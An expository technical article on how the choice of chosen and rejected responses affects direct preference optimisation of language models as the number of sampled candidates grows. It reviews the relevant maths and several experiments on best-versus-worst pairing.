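# How the Choice of Preference Pairs Affects Preference Optimisation as Data Grows

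## How preference pairs are built and what it means for the data to grow

Preference optimisation trains a language model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as better (the chosen response) and the other as worse (the rejected response). Training makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. Developers usually do this once the model can already follow instructions, to make its answers more helpful or safer.

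In the method's original form, a developer sampled two responses to a prompt and a person said which was better, so there was little to decide about the pairs. Now a developer can sample two hundred responses to one prompt and have a second model score them all, which gives 19,900 possible pairs. The developer has to choose which of them to train on, and the best choice may depend on how many responses were sampled. Researchers have studied this mostly on models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and their results may not hold for the leading commercial models, which are far larger.

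### Learning from demonstrations and from comparisons

Before preference optimisation, a model is normally trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to reproduce good example answers. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$, the loss is $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the answer. Minimising this loss makes the example answers more probable. SFT data contain no bad answers, so they don't directly show the model what to avoid.

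A reward model is a model that gives a response a score, $r(x, y)$, which should be higher for responses that people prefer. It is often a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an excellent one, so developers fit reward models to comparisons. For this they need an assumption about how scores relate to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

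$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most likely. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same amount to every score for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities. A score of 4 can therefore mean different quality on different prompts, and scores are comparable only within a prompt.

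### The DPO loss

Before 2023 the standard next step was reinforcement learning. The model wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm pushed the model towards higher scores while a penalty kept it close to its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can train on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning stage. Their starting point was that the penalised problem has a known exact solution. Solving it for the reward gives

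$$r(x, y) = \hat r_\theta(x, y) + \beta \log Z(x), \qquad \hat r_\theta(x, y) = \beta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a fixed copy of the model from before this stage (normally the SFT model), and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. $Z(x)$ is a normalising term that is very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), with $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one:

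$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(m_\theta)\big], \qquad m_\theta = \hat r_\theta(x, y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x, y_l)$$

The average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over the pairs in the training set, and $m_\theta$ is the implicit reward margin. The margin is the increase in the chosen response's log-probability relative to the reference model, minus the same quantity for the rejected response, all multiplied by $\beta$. The loss falls as this margin grows. Because the loss depends only on the difference, it can fall even while the chosen response becomes less probable, if the rejected response's log-probability falls by more.

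The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x, y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x, y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The last bracket sets the direction of the update, towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. The $\sigma$ factor in front of it weights each pair between 0 and 1. The weight is close to 1 when the model ranks the pair wrongly by a wide margin and close to 0 when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin, so a pair contributes less to the update as the model learns it. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause the model to degenerate.

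At the first training step, the model and the reference model are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of exactly 0.5. A pair's weight falls to 0.12 when its implicit reward margin reaches 2, and is below 0.01 when the margin reaches 5. How soon a pair reaches these margins depends on $\beta$, which developers set very differently. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, used 0.01 for three of their four models, while the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese and English models, gives a value of 0.5. An implicit reward margin of 2 requires a relative shift in log-probability of 200 when $\beta$ is 0.01, but only 4 when it is 0.5.

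Neither formula contains a score from a reward model, and the training data consist only of triples of prompt, winner and loser. The reward margin is the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. If one pair's responses score 7.1 and 7.0 and another's score 9 and 2, the margins are 0.1 and 7, but DPO gives both pairs the same weight at the start. Any later difference in weight comes from the probabilities of the texts. The margin therefore affects DPO training only by determining which responses are paired.

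Human labels can carry some of this information. Under Bradley-Terry, a close pair would split a group of annotators perhaps 55 to 45, and a data set that recorded both verdicts would keep the model from learning a strong preference between the two responses. A pipeline that always marks the higher-scored response as chosen loses this information, because it treats a lead of 0.1 and a lead of 7 alike as certain wins. This is a good reason to analyse DPO without assuming that the labels follow Bradley-Terry, as *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) does. Its formula for the policy that minimises the loss contains only the reference model, $\beta$, and how often each text occurs as chosen and as rejected.

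### The usual pipeline

DPO made the reward model unnecessary during training, but developers soon brought it back as a tool for producing the data. The common routine, as Xiao and colleagues describe it, goes like this:

1. Sample N responses to a prompt from the model that is about to be trained. These are the candidates, and because they come from the model itself they are on-policy responses.
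2. Score every candidate with a reward model.
3. Take the highest-scored candidate as chosen and the lowest-scored as rejected, and discard the rest.
4. Do this for every prompt, then train the model with DPO on the resulting pairs.

Step 3 pairs the best response with the worst. Much later work takes its settings from *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), which sampled N = 5 responses per prompt at a temperature of 0.8 (the temperature controls how varied the samples are) and ranked them with a small model called PairRM. The responses came from the model itself, to reduce the mismatch between the data and what the model would write. *SimPO* went through the prompts once and did not repeat the cycle on the improved model. A stronger reward model improved the results significantly, which fits with the scores having their effect through which texts are chosen. Five candidates have since become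 customary. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025), for example, uses the same routine and cites earlier work as showing that five are enough for significant gains.

Most of the prompts in these experiments come from *UltraFeedback*, for which Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 prompts from six public data sets. For each prompt, they picked four models at random from a pool of 17, collected an answer from each, and had GPT-4 score every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Some researchers use only the prompts and sample their own candidate answers. Others train on the original answers, which are off-policy because other models wrote them.

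In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) used best-versus-random pairing instead of best-versus-worst. For each prompt, they took the four UltraFeedback answers and paired the one with the highest average score with a random one of the other three. They preferred this to using the lowest-scored answer because it made the rejected responses more diverse and the training task harder. Their version of the data became a standard dataset, with 61,100 training pairs by the count in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026). *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an open recipe for the late stages of training, also draws the rejected response at random from the lower-rated answers. It applies the recipe to models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

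Developers still use best-versus-worst pairing in 2026, but they also filter the pairs. LLM-jp-4's developers sampled four responses per prompt and had a judge model give each an integer score, from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. They kept a helpfulness pair only if the best response scored above 6 and led the worst by at least 2 points, and they dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. Integer scores from four candidates often tie, so the developers broke ties at random and allowed up to two rejected responses per prompt. According to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, this left 154,561 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 144,131 for the 32-billion-parameter model. The thresholds and the length rule exclude pairs, but the loss does not use the scores here either.

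### How researchers measure the result

Most comparisons of pairing methods rely on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions. For each instruction, GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with a baseline answer, also written by GPT-4 Turbo, and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. For example, when Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on their best-versus-worst pairs, its length-corrected win rate rose from 26.0% to 40.3%.

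The correction matters because the judge favours long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked the baseline model for brief answers and then for detailed ones, and its win rate went from 22.9% to 64.3%. To correct for this, they fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from which model answered, the difference in length between the two answers, and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero to get the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of the win rate if both answers were equally long. With this correction, the baseline model's win rate went only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same two requests. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

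Length-controlled win rates are still somewhat sensitive to length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that length instructions alone moved one model's rate between 23% and 29%. With 805 instructions, a win rate near 45% also has a standard error of up to about 1.8 points, so a difference of one or two points between two ways of pairing is weak evidence unless it recurs across several models. GPT-4 Turbo is an old baseline, so a high win rate against it doesn't make a model strong by 2026 standards, but the score can still be used to compare two training sets for the same model.

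### Four things that "more data" can mean

Claims that DPO improves or stops improving with more data can refer to different experiments. In the table, N is the number of candidates per prompt and M is the number of preference pairs in the training set.

| What grows | N | M | What enters the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates per prompt | rises | unchanged | more extreme responses to the same prompts |
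| Prompts | unchanged | rises | responses to new prompts |
| Pairs per prompt | unchanged | rises | the same responses in new combinations |
| Rounds of sampling and training | unchanged in each round | rises in total | responses from an updated model |

Raising N, the number of responses sampled per prompt, increases the compute needed for sampling and scoring but leaves training compute roughly unchanged. On the UltraFeedback prompts, N = 5 means about 320,000 responses and N = 200 means about 12.8 million, but taking one pair per prompt gives about 64,000 pairs in both cases. The extra compute is used only to choose the two responses in each pair.

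The evidence of benefit is clearest for adding more prompts. In *Tulu 3*, models trained on more pairs, each with its own prompt, did noticeably better on several benchmarks. The final mixes held 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter one. Prompts not used in SFT worked slightly better than reused ones, although the best mix contained both.

The same developers also tried making more pairs from the same prompts. UltraFeedback has four answers to each prompt, which allow six pairs, so they could grow the set from 64,000 pairs to 180,000 and then to 383,000 without any new responses. The average score at 383,000 was about the same as at 64,000, and scores fell slightly on AlpacaEval and on two tests of reading and arithmetic. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result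 from a much smaller experiment, in which a small model learned to write sonnets. There, 325 pairs from 65 prompts brought no gain over SFT, while 65 pairs on prompts unseen in SFT brought a very slight one. Differences that small would prove little on their own, but the UltraFeedback result rests on far more data.

The choice among a prompt's possible pairs may still matter, because both experiments added combinations without selecting them for what a model could learn from them. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) observes that people who collect human labels commonly generate a few responses per prompt and label either one pair or all of them. It proposes generating more candidates and spending a fixed labelling budget on selected pairs, which raises N while keeping M low.

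Adding a round of sampling and training changes more than the other ways of adding pairs do. After the first round, a developer can sample new responses from the improved model and also make it the new reference model, from which DPO measures change. As *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out, both the responses and the reference model can then move towards better answers. But more rounds don't always help. In the experiments of *TPMM-DPO* (2026), plain repeated DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 28.7% in the second round and fell to 23.4% in the third. A variant that builds each new reference model as a weighted merge of earlier models reached 38.8% in the third round. These win rates are against GPT-4.1-nano, so they aren't comparable with AlpacaEval 2 scores against GPT-4 Turbo. The fall under plain DPO shows that a model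 can get worse even as the total number of pairs grows, and the variant's result suggests that the reference model contributed to the fall.

### What more candidates do to the gap

Simple arithmetic shows how strongly N changes a pair. Xiao and colleagues plotted the scores of 400 responses to each of two prompts, under two reward models, and found them approximately normal. Suppose that the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution exactly, and measure each score in standard deviations from the mean for that prompt. For the best of N candidates to land at a value $z$, one candidate has to land there and the other N − 1 have to fall below it. The expected best score is therefore

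$$E_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \, N \, \varphi(z)\, \Phi(z)^{N-1}\, dz$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi(z)$ the probability of a value below $z$. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the general version for any rank. The integral has no simple closed form for general N, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists computed values up to N = 200. By symmetry the expected worst score is $-E_N$, so the expected gap under best-versus-worst pairing is $2E_N$. Best-versus-random pairing takes one more step. All N candidates average zero in expectation, so the N − 1 that remain after removing the best average $-E_N/(N-1)$, and the expected gap is $E_N \cdot N/(N-1)$.

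| N | Expected best score | Expected worst score | Gap, best versus worst | Gap, best versus random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | −0.56 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 1.16 | −1.16 | 2.33 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 1.87 | −1.87 | 3.73 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 2.51 | −2.51 | 5.02 | 2.53 |
| 200 | 2.75 | −2.75 | 5.49 | 2.76 |

Each further standard deviation of gap between the best and worst candidates takes more samples than the last. Going from 5 candidates to 20 widens the gap by 1.4 standard deviations with 15 extra samples, while going from 20 to 200 widens it by another 1.8 with 180 more. Xiao and colleagues use the approximation $E_N \approx \sqrt{2 \log N}$, which has the right general shape but is an upper bound, and a loose one for small N. At N = 5 it gives 1.79, where the exact value is 1.16. It also implies that the gap grows 1.8-fold between N = 5 and N = 200, when the true factor is 2.4, so it understates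 how much the training sets built at those two values differ.

If one standard deviation equalled one unit on the Bradley-Terry scale, a person would prefer the best candidate to the worst 91% of the time at N = 5 and 99.6% of the time at N = 200. DPO receives the same label in both cases, and only the texts differ. At N = 200, the rejected response is the kind of answer the model gives about once in two hundred attempts.

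Real scores don't fit this picture exactly. They can be skewed or clustered, and when a judge gives whole numbers from 1 to 10, extra candidates produce ties at the top of the scale. The standard deviation also varies from prompt to prompt. With N = 5, the expected gap is about 1.2 points on a prompt where the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, and 4.7 points where it is 2. A fixed minimum gap like the one for LLM-jp-4 will therefore tend to remove prompts on which the model's answers are all about equally good or equally bad.

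In the table, raising N from 5 to 200 under best-versus-worst pairing improves the expected chosen response by 1.58 standard deviations and worsens the expected rejected response by the same amount. Xiao and colleagues found that this pairing stops helping and often does harm as N becomes large, but because both responses change with N, raising N alone cannot show which one is responsible. To find out, researchers have to hold the quality of one response fixed and vary the other's.

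## The case for pairing the best response with the worst

Pairing the best response with the worst gives each prompt the widest reward margin its candidates allow. The case for it is that a wide margin makes a wrong label unlikely and shows the model a clear difference between a good answer and a bad one. The model should then learn faster and gain more from each pair.

### Fewer wrong labels

Reward models make most of their mistakes on pairs of responses with similar scores. Suppose that a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and that quality and error follow normal distributions with the same spread. The reward model then ranks two random responses correctly 75% of the time. But when two scores differ by $g$ standard deviations, the probability that the higher-scored response is better is $\Phi(g/\sqrt{2})$. This is 53% for a gap of 0.1, 95% for a gap of 2.33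 (the expected gap between the best and worst of five candidates), and 99.6% for a gap of 3.73 (the expected gap among twenty). So a developer can get much more reliable labels from a mediocre reward model by pairing only the highest- and lowest-scored responses.

Wrong labels also do disproportionate damage in DPO, because once the model has learned the right order from the other pairs, the update gives a mislabelled pair more weight than a correct one.

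*Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with four candidates that score 0.9, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.05. Three of the six possible pairs contain the clear winner. The other three have gaps of 0.05 or less, which may be pure noise, yet DPO treats all six pairs alike. Best-versus-worst pairing keeps only the pair with scores of 0.9 and 0.05.

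Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) made an early version of this argument for training reward models in *West-of-N*, whose name joins "best-of-N" and "worst-of-N". They started with a preference model trained on human comparisons. For each new prompt, they sampled 64 responses and used a knockout tournament to find the best and the worst. They then trained a new reward model on an equal mix of human pairs and these synthetic ones. They note that other researchers, including Meng and colleagues, were selecting pairs the same way to build DPO data at about the same time.

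Pace and colleagues also proved that if the first model's predicted preference probabilities are never wrong by more than $\epsilon$, the probability that the selected pair has the right label is at least $1 - 2\epsilon$ in the limit of large N. The proof assumes that the true preference is practically certain for some pair of responses. The first model therefore gives that pair a probability of at least $1 - \epsilon$. The selected pair has the highest predicted probability, so its prediction is at least as high, and its true probability is at most $\epsilon$ lower than predicted. With an error of at most 0.05, the label is right at least 90% of the time.

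The argument's weak point is that the error bound has to hold for every pair, including the strangest texts in a large sample. A search for extreme scores tends to find the texts that a model misjudges most. Pace and colleagues recognised this risk but saw no sign of it at N = 64. Using GPT-4 as a judge, they found that the labels became more accurate as N rose.

The table below gives their results for 11-billion-parameter models on summaries of Reddit posts. For the last column, each reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, and a separate model compared that summary with a single ordinary one.

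| Training data for the reward model | Agreement with human comparisons | Win rate of the picked summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons only | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Plus pairs from N = 2 | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Plus best-versus-random pairs | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Plus best-versus-worst pairs | 72.5% | 90.4% |

The synthetic pairs reduced agreement with people unless they matched the best response with the worst, as expected from the label-noise argument. But label noise doesn't explain everything, because best-versus-random pairs reduced agreement and still improved the picked summaries.

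The argument also applies only to model-generated labels. Earlier work on summarisation found that removing low-confidence comparisons from human-labelled data made the reward model worse. Pace and colleagues suggest that close pairs can still be useful when people label them, because human labels reflect real preferences more accurately than the first model's labels do.

### A clear contrast, even with correct labels

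If wide margins helped only by preventing wrong labels, they would stop helping once every label was right. Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this in *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*. They generated about 48,000 prompts, each with four to six requirements that a program can check, such as "include exactly seven parentheses" or "end with a one-sentence summary". A response's score is the share of requirements it meets. The score doesn't measure writing quality, but the labels are essentially always right about which response meets more requirements.

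They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on pairs from two sources. For rejection sampling, they drew 64 independent responses per prompt and chose pairs with the scores they wanted. For tree search, they had the model write responses in stages, with several continuations at each stage, and paired responses that shared a beginning and then diverged. The table shows the scores after training on IFEval, a separate test with different checkable requirements. The score is the percentage of responses that meet every requirement. Before DPO, the model scored 71.71.

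| Requirements met by chosen and rejected response | Rejection sampling | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1, out of 4 | 79.24 | 79.48 |
| 4 and 2, out of 4 | 77.44 | 77.76 |
| 4 and 3, out of 4 | 74.09 | 75.65 |
| 5 and 2, out of 5 | 76.32 | 76.59 |
| 5 and 3, out of 5 | 74.13 | 76.14 |
| 5 and 4, out of 5 | 72.40 | 74.06 |

Within each group of three rows, the training sets were the same size and had the same number of prompts. Under both methods, the trained model got worse each time the rejected responses got better. With rejection sampling, training on the narrowest pairs removed between two thirds and almost all of the benefit of DPO. Wrong labels cannot explain this, so the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses must itself help.

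A plausible explanation is that two responses to a prompt differ in many ways unrelated to quality, such as wording and the order of points. DPO pushes the model towards everything in the chosen response and away from everything in the rejected one, so when the difference in quality is small, most of that push is irrelevant. The tree-search results fit this explanation. The responses in those pairs share a beginning, which removes some of the irrelevant differences, and narrow margins reduce performance less.

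More data can make up for some of the lost contrast. In another comparison, Kim and colleagues gave both methods the same number of training pairs at each margin, but let that number vary between margins. The tree search had produced many more narrow pairs than wide ones. With four requirements, the model trained on its narrowest pairs now scored 79.59, about the same as the 79.48 for the widest. With five requirements, it scored 75.15, still behind 76.59. So the model learned more from a wide pair than from a narrow one, but a developer with plenty of narrow pairs may not lose much by using them.

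The widest pairs were not always best on their own. Kim and colleagues replaced some of the rejected responses in their tree-search data with better ones, keeping the dataset the same size. With four requirements, changing the rejected responses from ones that all met one requirement to a mixture that met one, two or three raised the IFEval score from 78.49 to 79.97. The mixture also did as well or better on three harder tests they had built. With five requirements, the same change lowered IFEval slightly, from 78.88 to 78.47, while two of the harder tests improved and one got worse. These differences are small. The experiment is better evidence for including some narrower pairs than for any particular mixture.

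### Faster learning

Chen and colleagues compared wide and narrow pairs directly, but in models that generate images from text. They generated four images per prompt and scored them with ImageReward, a reward model for images. They trained with DPO on all six pairs per prompt, on only the widest pair, or on only the narrowest. Training on the widest pairs improved the model fastest and gave the best final result. Training on the narrowest improved it slowly, and training on all six fell in between. They reported these results only as training curves, without numbers in the text, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

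The result shows that adding the other five pairs can be worse than leaving them out, but the middle candidates may still be useful. In the same setting, Chen and colleagues tried a loss that weights each image by how far its score lies above or below the average for its prompt, divided by the standard deviation. With this loss, training on all the images beat DPO on the widest pairs. Narrow pairs may therefore do harm mainly because DPO gives a lead of 0.02 the same label as a lead of 0.85. The result may not carry over to language models, because image models use a different form of DPO, which uses errors in removing noise from an image in place of the log-probabilities of a text.

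For a theoretical argument about speed, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, consider pairs that meet two conditions with the same threshold $\epsilon_0$:

$$|r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)| \ge \epsilon_0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad |m_\theta| / \beta \ge \epsilon_0$$

The first condition says that the true reward margin is wide, with rewards on the Bradley-Terry scale. The second says that the model in training also separates the two responses widely, relative to the reference model. Let $\gamma$ be the share of possible pairs that meet both. The theorem limits how large the gradient can remain during training:

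$$\min_t \|\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\|^2 \le \frac{\mathcal{L}_1 - \mathcal{L}^*}{\sum_t \alpha_t} + 2\beta^2 (1 + \gamma c_0)\, G^2\, \frac{\sum_t \alpha_t^2}{\sum_t \alpha_t}, \qquad c_0 = \sigma(\beta\epsilon_0)\,\sigma(-\beta\epsilon_0) - 1$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$, $G$ is an upper limit on the size of each step's gradient, $\mathcal{L}_1$ is the initial loss and $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the lowest possible loss. Since $c_0$ is negative, a larger $\gamma$ lowers the bound. This is because a flatter loss allows a stronger guarantee. The curvature of the loss for one pair is proportional to $\sigma(m_\theta)\,\sigma(-m_\theta)$, which is highest when the implicit reward margin is zero and falls as the margin widens. Su and colleagues conclude that developers should sample such pairs more often. Multiplying their frequency by $\mu$ replaces $\gamma$ with $\mu\gamma$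 in the bound.

The theorem's assumptions are far from real training. It gives every possible response its own free parameter, so training on one response does not generalise to similar ones. Before any reweighting, both responses in a pair come from a uniform distribution over all possible responses, most of which would be gibberish for a language model. The proof also assumes bounded gradients and learning rates whose squares have a finite sum.

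The statement also contains slips. Su and colleagues take $\mu$ between 0 and 1, which makes the favoured pairs rarer and raises the bound, but the speed-up requires a $\mu$ above 1. They also define $\gamma$ as an upper limit on the share of qualifying pairs across prompts, but the proof requires a lower limit. Both are easy to fix. The size of the benefit is a bigger problem, because the proof allows the curvature factor of all other pairs to be as high as 1, though it can never exceed 0.25. With $\beta = 0.1$, a threshold of 3 (a 95% preference) and a qualifying share of 30%, the published bound gives a 23% reduction in its second term. Using 0.25 instead of 1 makes the reduction less than 1%.

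The two conditions also don't quite match the advice drawn from them. Su and colleagues recommend pairs on which the reward and the model agree, but the conditions use absolute values, so a pair that the model confidently ranks the wrong way also qualifies. No pair qualifies at the first step, when every implicit reward margin is zero. Later, the pairs on which the model agrees with the reward by a wide margin are those it has largely learned, and DPO gives them little weight. A small gradient can mean that the model has little left to learn from the data, and the theorem doesn't measure answer quality. The experiments support wide margins much better than this bound does.

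### How many candidates the studies used

Chen and colleagues used four candidates (N = 4). If scores are normally distributed, the best and worst of four lie about 2.1 standard deviations apart, slightly less than at the usual N = 5.

Kim and colleagues used N = 64 for rejection sampling, but they picked pairs by a fixed number of requirements met rather than taking the best and worst of the 64. Their scores also cannot fall below zero, because they count the requirements a response meets. When they varied N from 4 to 64 and kept the required scores fixed, more candidates could not widen the score gap within a pair, and the gains levelled off at about N = 32.

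Pace and colleagues paired the best and worst of 64 responses, but they used the pairs to train reward models, which only have to recognise a bad response. DPO also changes what a language model writes. Su and colleagues' theorem does not involve sampling N candidates.

None of this evidence comes from training a language model with DPO on the best and worst responses from a large sample. Experiments with larger samples (N = 200 and 400) provide the main reason to prefer a less extreme rejected response.

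## The case for a moderately bad rejected response

Experiments with large samples suggest that the rejected response can be too bad. Xiao and colleagues trained models with DPO on pairs drawn from up to 400 candidates per prompt. Using the worst candidate as the rejected response worked less well than using one that was merely below average. They recommend a rejected response about two standard deviations below the mean score for its prompt. However, rejected responses anywhere from that point up to the mean worked about equally well, which supports a looser rule.

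### Where best-versus-worst pairing stops helping

Xiao and colleagues used four models. Two were raw pre-trained models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, which they first fine-tuned on example conversations. The other two, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, could already follow instructions. The team built best-versus-worst pairs from the UltraFeedback prompts in the usual way, with the reward model ArmoRM, and trained each model for one pass over the pairs.

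With few candidates, adding more helped every model. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Before DPO | N = 2 | N = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 7.50% | 10.69% | 16.58% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 6.90% | 15.12% | 16.03% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 23.75% | 31.86% | 45.23% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 17.63% | 21.97% | 30.96% |

Increasing the number of candidates (N) beyond the usual five did not bring lasting gains. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 46.88% at N = 20, then fell to 42.98% at N = 60 and 42.01% at N = 400, which was 3.2 points below its result at N = 5. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 improved slightly before it declined, and Llama-3-8B fluctuated without consistently improving.

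Other researchers have found that extra candidates stop helping, but not that they do harm. *InCo-DPO* (2025), which proposes a way of combining on-policy and off-policy text, reports that performance rises with N and then levels off, with five candidates giving the best balance between computation and performance. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) describes three rounds of training with a related method, using 1, 3, 5 or 7 samples per prompt. Length-controlled win rates ranged from 43.90% to 45.96%, with no trend. The number of pairs also varied, from 6,733 to 68,819, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of N. Seven samples are also too few to test for a decline, since Llama-3-8B-Instruct was still improving between N = 5 and N = 20.

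### Varying one response at a time

To find out which response caused the decline, Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 candidates per prompt and calculated the mean and standard deviation of their scores. They picked the candidates closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it, and added the best and worst candidates, for seven positions in total. They used distance from the mean rather than rank because scores are often skewed or bunched together, so candidates a few ranks apart can have almost equal scores in one part of the range and very different scores in another.

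Seven positions allow 21 pairings in which the chosen response has the higher score. Xiao and colleagues trained 84 models, one for each combination of pairing and starting model. Pairing a chosen response two standard deviations above the mean with a rejected response two below it usually gave the best results. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave 48.18%, about three points more than best-versus-worst pairing at N = 5. Pairs with little contrast did much worse. The same model reached only 34.63% when the chosen response was two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected response was one above. No pairing left a model worse than it was before DPO.

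They repeated part of the experiment with 400 candidates per prompt, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 11 pairings. The table below gives the length-controlled win rates. The figures in brackets are the expected gaps between the two responses' scores, in standard deviations, assuming the scores are normally distributed.

| Rejected response | Chosen: best of 400 | Chosen: two standard deviations above the mean |
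|---|---|---|
| Worst of 400 | 42.01% (5.9) | 39.35% (5.0) |
| Two below the mean | 49.09% (5.0) | 50.71% (4.0) |
| One below the mean | 48.27% (4.0) | 48.41% (3.0) |
| At the mean | 48.21% (3.0) | 46.79% (2.0) |
| One above the mean | 42.32% (2.0) | 35.15% (1.0) |
| Two above the mean | 28.42% (1.0) | not applicable |

Pairing the best and worst of five candidates gave a win rate of 45.23%, compared with 23.75% before DPO. (The original version of this table gives 16.58% for the model before DPO, which appears to be a copying error, since it is the score of the trained Llama-3-8B in the baseline results.) Even the worst of 400 candidates was therefore usable as the rejected response. When paired with the best, it produced 72% of the improvement that a response two standard deviations below the mean did.

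### A plateau with two edges

When the chosen response was the best of 400, moving the rejected response from two standard deviations below the mean up to the mean changed the win rate by less than one point, so there seems to be a range of good choices rather than a single best one. The win rate was about seven points lower when the rejected response was the worst candidate, and about six points lower when it was one standard deviation above the mean.

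The plateau was less flat when the chosen response lay two standard deviations above the mean, with the win rate falling from 50.71% to 46.79% over the same range. The gaps were one standard deviation narrower, so the contrast may have started to become too small. The five pairings that had a gap of at least three standard deviations and did not use the worst candidate as the rejected response all did well, with win rates of 48.2% to 50.7%.

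Some pairings in the table have the same gap, which helps to separate the effect of the gap's size from that of the responses' quality. Pairing the best candidate with one two standard deviations below the mean gives a gap of 5.0 and a win rate of 49.09%. Pairing a response two standard deviations above the mean with the worst candidate gives the same gap and a win rate of 39.35%. The chosen responses differ too, but that can hardly explain a loss of nearly ten points, because when the rejected response was two standard deviations below the mean, choosing the response two standard deviations above the mean did slightly better than choosing the best candidate. The harm therefore seems to come from using the worst candidate as the rejected response. This counts against Xiao and colleagues' own explanation, that the training signal saturates as the gap grows.

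The results at smaller gaps support using clearly weak responses as the rejected ones. The table has two pairings for each gap from one to four standard deviations, and in one of them both the chosen and rejected responses are about a standard deviation lower. The lower pairing did better at every gap, by 6.7, 4.5, 0.2 and 2.4 points as the gap widened. The two largest differences arose where the higher pairing's rejected response was above the mean, so DPO was pushing the model away from answers better than its average.

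The training loss did not reliably predict these results. Xiao and colleagues tracked it for six training sets that all used the best candidate as the chosen response. The loss fell furthest when the rejected response was the worst candidate, although rejected responses nearer the middle produced better models. When the rejected response was two standard deviations above the mean, the loss hardly fell, which suggests that the model could not distinguish the two responses.

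Pan and colleagues argue that the choice of rejected response often matters little and that extra candidates help mainly by supplying a better chosen response. The plateau fits this view, but the drop at the worst candidate does not. The plateau also only partly supports pairing the best candidate with a random one. A random candidate's expected score is the mean, but if scores are normally distributed, it will be more than one standard deviation above the mean for about 16% of prompts, and results were much worse with rejected responses in that range.

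### How much could be chance

Each figure that Xiao and colleagues report comes from one training run and has no error bars, so some of the top pairing's lead over the other 20 is probably due to luck.

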